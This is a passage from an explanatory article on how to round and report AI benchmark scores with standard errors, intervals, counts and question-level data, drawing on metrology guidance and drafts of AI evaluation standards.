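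The "±" sign can still mislead, because PDG uses it for one standard error on each side and many readers expect a wider interval. JCGM therefore recommends avoiding the sign for standard errors and writing 0.850(11) or 0.850(0.011) instead. It also notes that health and safety uses often need a wider interval. The usual method is to double the standard error, which gives about 95% confidence, and to state the multiplier. The example becomes 0.850 ± 0.023. Doubling the rounded 0.011 would give 0.022, which is why NIST tells calibration laboratories not to round intermediate results.

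Some laboratories have to follow the two-digit rule. ISOBudgets' *How to Round Uncertainty to 2 Significant Digits (ISO 17025)*, a consultancy's guide for accredited laboratories, says an auditor can mark down a mismatch between the digits of a result and those of its uncertainty. PDG may leave a measurement out of its averages if the experimenters gave no error. Most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed would risk exclusion under that rule.

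The Python package postinfer rounds a value and its error by the PDG rule. AI evaluation programs could do the same instead of printing every score to four decimals.

### What rounding costs

JCGM gives a formula that measures the information lost by rounding. If the true value could be anywhere within a distance a of the printed one, with every position equally likely, the standard uncertainty is a/√3. Rounding to two decimals makes a equal to 0.005, so the uncertainty from rounding is 0.0029. Independent uncertainties combine through their squares:

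√(0.0113² + 0.0029²) = 0.0117

For a 1,000-question test, printing 0.85 instead of 0.850 thus raises the standard error by about 3%. That is a small cost, equivalent to losing about 60 of the questions. The cost grows with the size of the test:

| Questions | Standard error | After rounding to two decimals | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0252 | 0.0254 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.0113 | 0.0117 | 3% |
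| 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0046 | 29% |

Rounding does more harm to comparisons. In the earlier example of two models that scored 0.854 and 0.846 on the same 1,000 questions, the difference had a standard error of 0.0035. Rounding both scores to two decimals raises that standard error by more than 50%, to 0.0053.

Rounding can also hide which side of a threshold a result was on. Suppose a medical trial compares the risk of a heart attack with and without a drug, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the risks has an upper limit of 0.996. A ratio of 1 would mean that the drug makes no difference, and the interval just excludes it. With two decimals, the upper limit becomes 1.00, and readers can no longer tell that the interval excludes 1.

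A rule-out threshold can cause the same problem. Suppose a developer clears a model only if the one-sided 95% upper limit of its score is below 0.87. A model that gets 850 of 1,000 answers right has a limit of 0.8686, so it passes. But if the report rounds the limit to 0.87, the model appears to have failed. Such a narrow pass is not very reassuring, but readers should be able to check that the developer followed its own rule.

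The rule should also specify whether to round a score before comparing it with the limit. ASTM calls the two options the Absolute Method and the Rounding Method, and considers it essential to name the one in use. JCGM also warns against confusing a measurement's uncertainty with a safety limit. If a developer set the limit at 0.87 because it believes the real danger starts at 0.95, it should state that margin separately and not include it in the uncertainty interval.

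Denker's two rules are to print enough digits to avoid losing information by accident, and few enough to be convenient. For scores on a 1,000-question test, three decimals satisfy both rules, since they preserve the exact count of correct answers and take only one more character than two decimals.

### Standard errors in brackets

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* proposes a table format for AI scores that follows the practice of other sciences. The standard error appears in brackets under each score, and a separate column gives the number of questions. The example would appear as 85.0% with (1.1%) beneath it and 1,000 in the questions column. Apart from the percentage signs, this is the same as JCGM's 0.850(0.011).

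When questions come in groups, Miller adds a column for the number of groups and uses the clustered standard error. Suppose the 1,000 questions are about 100 passages, ten on each, and results within a passage are weakly correlated (a ρ of 0.2 in the survey formula). The standard error rises by about two thirds, from 1.1 points to 1.9, and the entry becomes 85.0% (1.9%), with the score's digits unchanged.

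A separate table compares models that answered the same questions. It gives the difference between their scores, its standard error and 95% interval, and the correlation between their marks. For the earlier pair of models that got 850 and 830 right, the row would show a difference of +2.0%, a standard error of 0.8%, an interval from +0.5% to +3.5%, and a correlation of 0.78.

Printing related numbers together also exposes mistakes. In Miller's example table of fictional models, the standard errors for HumanEval are 3.2 and 3.0 points, but with 164 unrelated questions and the scores shown, they could be at most about 2.9 and 2.7.

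### Printing the counts

Polderman (2020), in *Editors should allow only significant digits*, objects to sentences such as "Out of 80 experiments, 45 (56.3%) had a favourable outcome." The decimal is useless because 44 favourable outcomes would be 55% and 46 would be 58%, so "56%" already identifies the count. In a larger sample of 623, counts of 237 and 238 both round to 38%. When that difference matters, Polderman recommends printing the counts instead of adding decimals.

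The benchmark result would then be "850 of 1,000 (85%)". From these counts, readers can calculate as many decimals as they like, as well as the Wilson interval from 0.827 to 0.871, and they don't have to guess whether a final zero is meaningful.

Counts don't work for tests with partial marks or weighted averages, and they can mislead when a model takes a test several times. If an evaluator asked each of the 1,000 questions five times, the result might be 4,250 of 5,000. A reader who treated these as 5,000 separate questions would calculate a standard error of 0.005, but if the model nearly always repeats its answers, the correct figure is still about 0.011. Miller warns evaluators against pooling repeated answers, so a count should come with the number of questions and the number of attempts.

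### What official guidance asks for

NIST has observed that many reports comparing AI systems ignore uncertainty. In January 2026, it published a draft guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, for public comment. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, discusses the draft's advice on reporting. The draft covers statistical analysis and uncertainty, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as averages. It also encourages them to release transcripts and qualify their claims. It treats the number of attempts per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, and used five per task in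 their own study. Neither NIST's announcement nor the Princeton comment has a rule for decimal places.

In its February 2026 report on statistical models, AI 800-3, NIST asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, because the two have different intervals. The standard error of 0.011 in the example applies to generalized accuracy and is too large for benchmark accuracy.

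NIST also tried a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability. With data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, this approach often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. It also requires more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose, although nothing in the report is mandatory.

The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting a standard error, a confidence interval or a Bayesian interval with every result. It also recommends calculating how many questions the test needs and keeping full logs of the model's answers and the grader's marks. The guide is voluntary and has no rule about digits.

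One of the guide's recommendations makes scores less precise. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best results from a model, and if they do this on the same questions they report, the score will be too high. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for these adjustments and the other 20% to 30% for the final score. If the example test had 1,000 questions, the final score would use 200 to 300 of them, and its standard error would be between 0.021 and 0.025 instead of 0.011. The evaluator accepts a larger sampling error to avoid a systematic one. This is usually worthwhile because readers can see the sampling error in the interval.

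Government testers already publish intervals. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has a chart of how well models can write working attacks on software, with error bars labeled in the caption as 95% confidence intervals.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to being binding. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. According to the Network's guide, the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must be sound on its own terms, hold outside the test, and come out the same when someone repeats the work. These requirements don't specify how to report a score, but a developer could hardly demonstrate reproducibility by reporting 0.850 alone.

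STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Reed, Righetti and others proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests, is more specific. Developers who follow it report the number of test items and a measure of uncertainty, but it is voluntary.

Guidance is also spreading to other kinds of tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments in November on a draft about uplift, or how much AI improves people's ability to do a task.

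### Three policies compared

A publisher could print fewer digits, print full digits with an interval, or print counts and release the mark for every question.

| Policy | The example result | What readers can work out | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer digits | 0.85 | The approximate score | The uncertainty and the number of questions |
| Full digits with an interval | 0.850 (95% interval 0.828 to 0.872) | How precise the score is, and whether a threshold is inside the interval | A precise comparison with another model on the same questions |
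| Counts with question-level data | 850 of 1,000, with a file of marks | Any interval, paired comparisons, and new scores without faulty questions | Any error in the marks themselves |

Rounding a score to fewer digits shows uncertainty in the number itself, so it isn't lost in copying as a separate interval can be. But even two decimals imply too much precision for a test of 1,000 questions, and rounding to one doesn't help. A score of 0.85 would become 0.9, which implies a range from 0.85 to 0.95, and about half of the plausible values are below that range.

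Reporting a score's full digits with an interval suits most results tables. But people may quote the score without the interval, so a publisher could write "85%" in the summary and keep 0.850 and its interval for the table.

Question-level data are best for anyone who wants to check or reuse a result. JCGM suggests that authors ask whether they have given enough information for others to update the result later. Suppose an audit finds that 20 of the 1,000 questions have faulty answer keys, and that the model was marked wrong on 16 of them. Anyone with the file can drop those questions and recalculate the score as 846 out of 980, or 0.863. A reader who has only "0.850 ± 0.011" would have to wait for the developer to do it.

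If the file includes repeated attempts at each question, readers can also use it to distinguish models with the same average score. One model might average 0.850 by failing the same 150 questions every time, and another by failing a different 150 in each run. The Princeton researchers point out that a developer can work on a fixed set of failures but can't do much to prepare for unpredictable ones. An average also counts a harmless formatting mistake and a deleted database as equal failures, and readers would need the transcripts to tell them apart.

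Publishing the questions risks contamination, so the Network's guide recommends keeping questions or answers private. In tests of dangerous skills, the questions may also be hazardous. A developer can avoid both problems by releasing only each question's number, mark and group. Outsiders could then recalculate the intervals and compare models, but they couldn't check whether the answer key was right.

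### Making room for systematic error

If a quarter of the questions had leaked and raised a model's score from 0.80 to 0.850, the score reported under any of the three policies would be wrong. JCGM advises correcting the result for any known systematic effect rather than leaving it uncorrected and widening the interval. Suppose an audit estimates that leaks added 0.020 to the example score, with a standard uncertainty of 0.010. The corrected score is 0.830, and the combined uncertainty is √(0.0113² + 0.010²), or 0.015.

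Physicists often report statistical and systematic errors separately. PDG usually prints the statistical error first, which would give 0.830 ± 0.011 ± 0.010. Readers can then see that a longer test would shrink only the 0.011.

AI evaluators rarely have such a neat estimate. JCGM also accepts uncertainties based on judgement rather than repeated measurements, as long as the author explains them. If an evaluator thinks a different grader could move the score by up to 0.02 in either direction, the formula for rounding gives a standard uncertainty of 0.012. Combining this with the sampling error of the original 0.850 gives a total of 0.016. The 0.02 is a guess, but leaving it out would assume that changing the grader has no effect on the score.

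Disagreement between evaluators can reveal errors that nobody has identified. Suppose three evaluators test a model on separate sets of 1,000 questions and get 0.830, 0.850 and 0.870, each with an error of about 0.011. The average is 0.850, and if only chance were at work, its error would be about 0.0065. But the scores are further apart than chance would usually put them. In such cases, PDG multiplies the error of the average by

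S = √(χ² / (N − 1))

where N is the number of measurements. To get χ², PDG divides each measurement's distance from the average by its error, squares the results and adds them up. Here S is about 1.8, and the result becomes 0.850 ± 0.012. The method assumes that the evaluators made different mistakes. If a leak had raised all three scores by the same amount, the gaps between them would not change, and neither would S.
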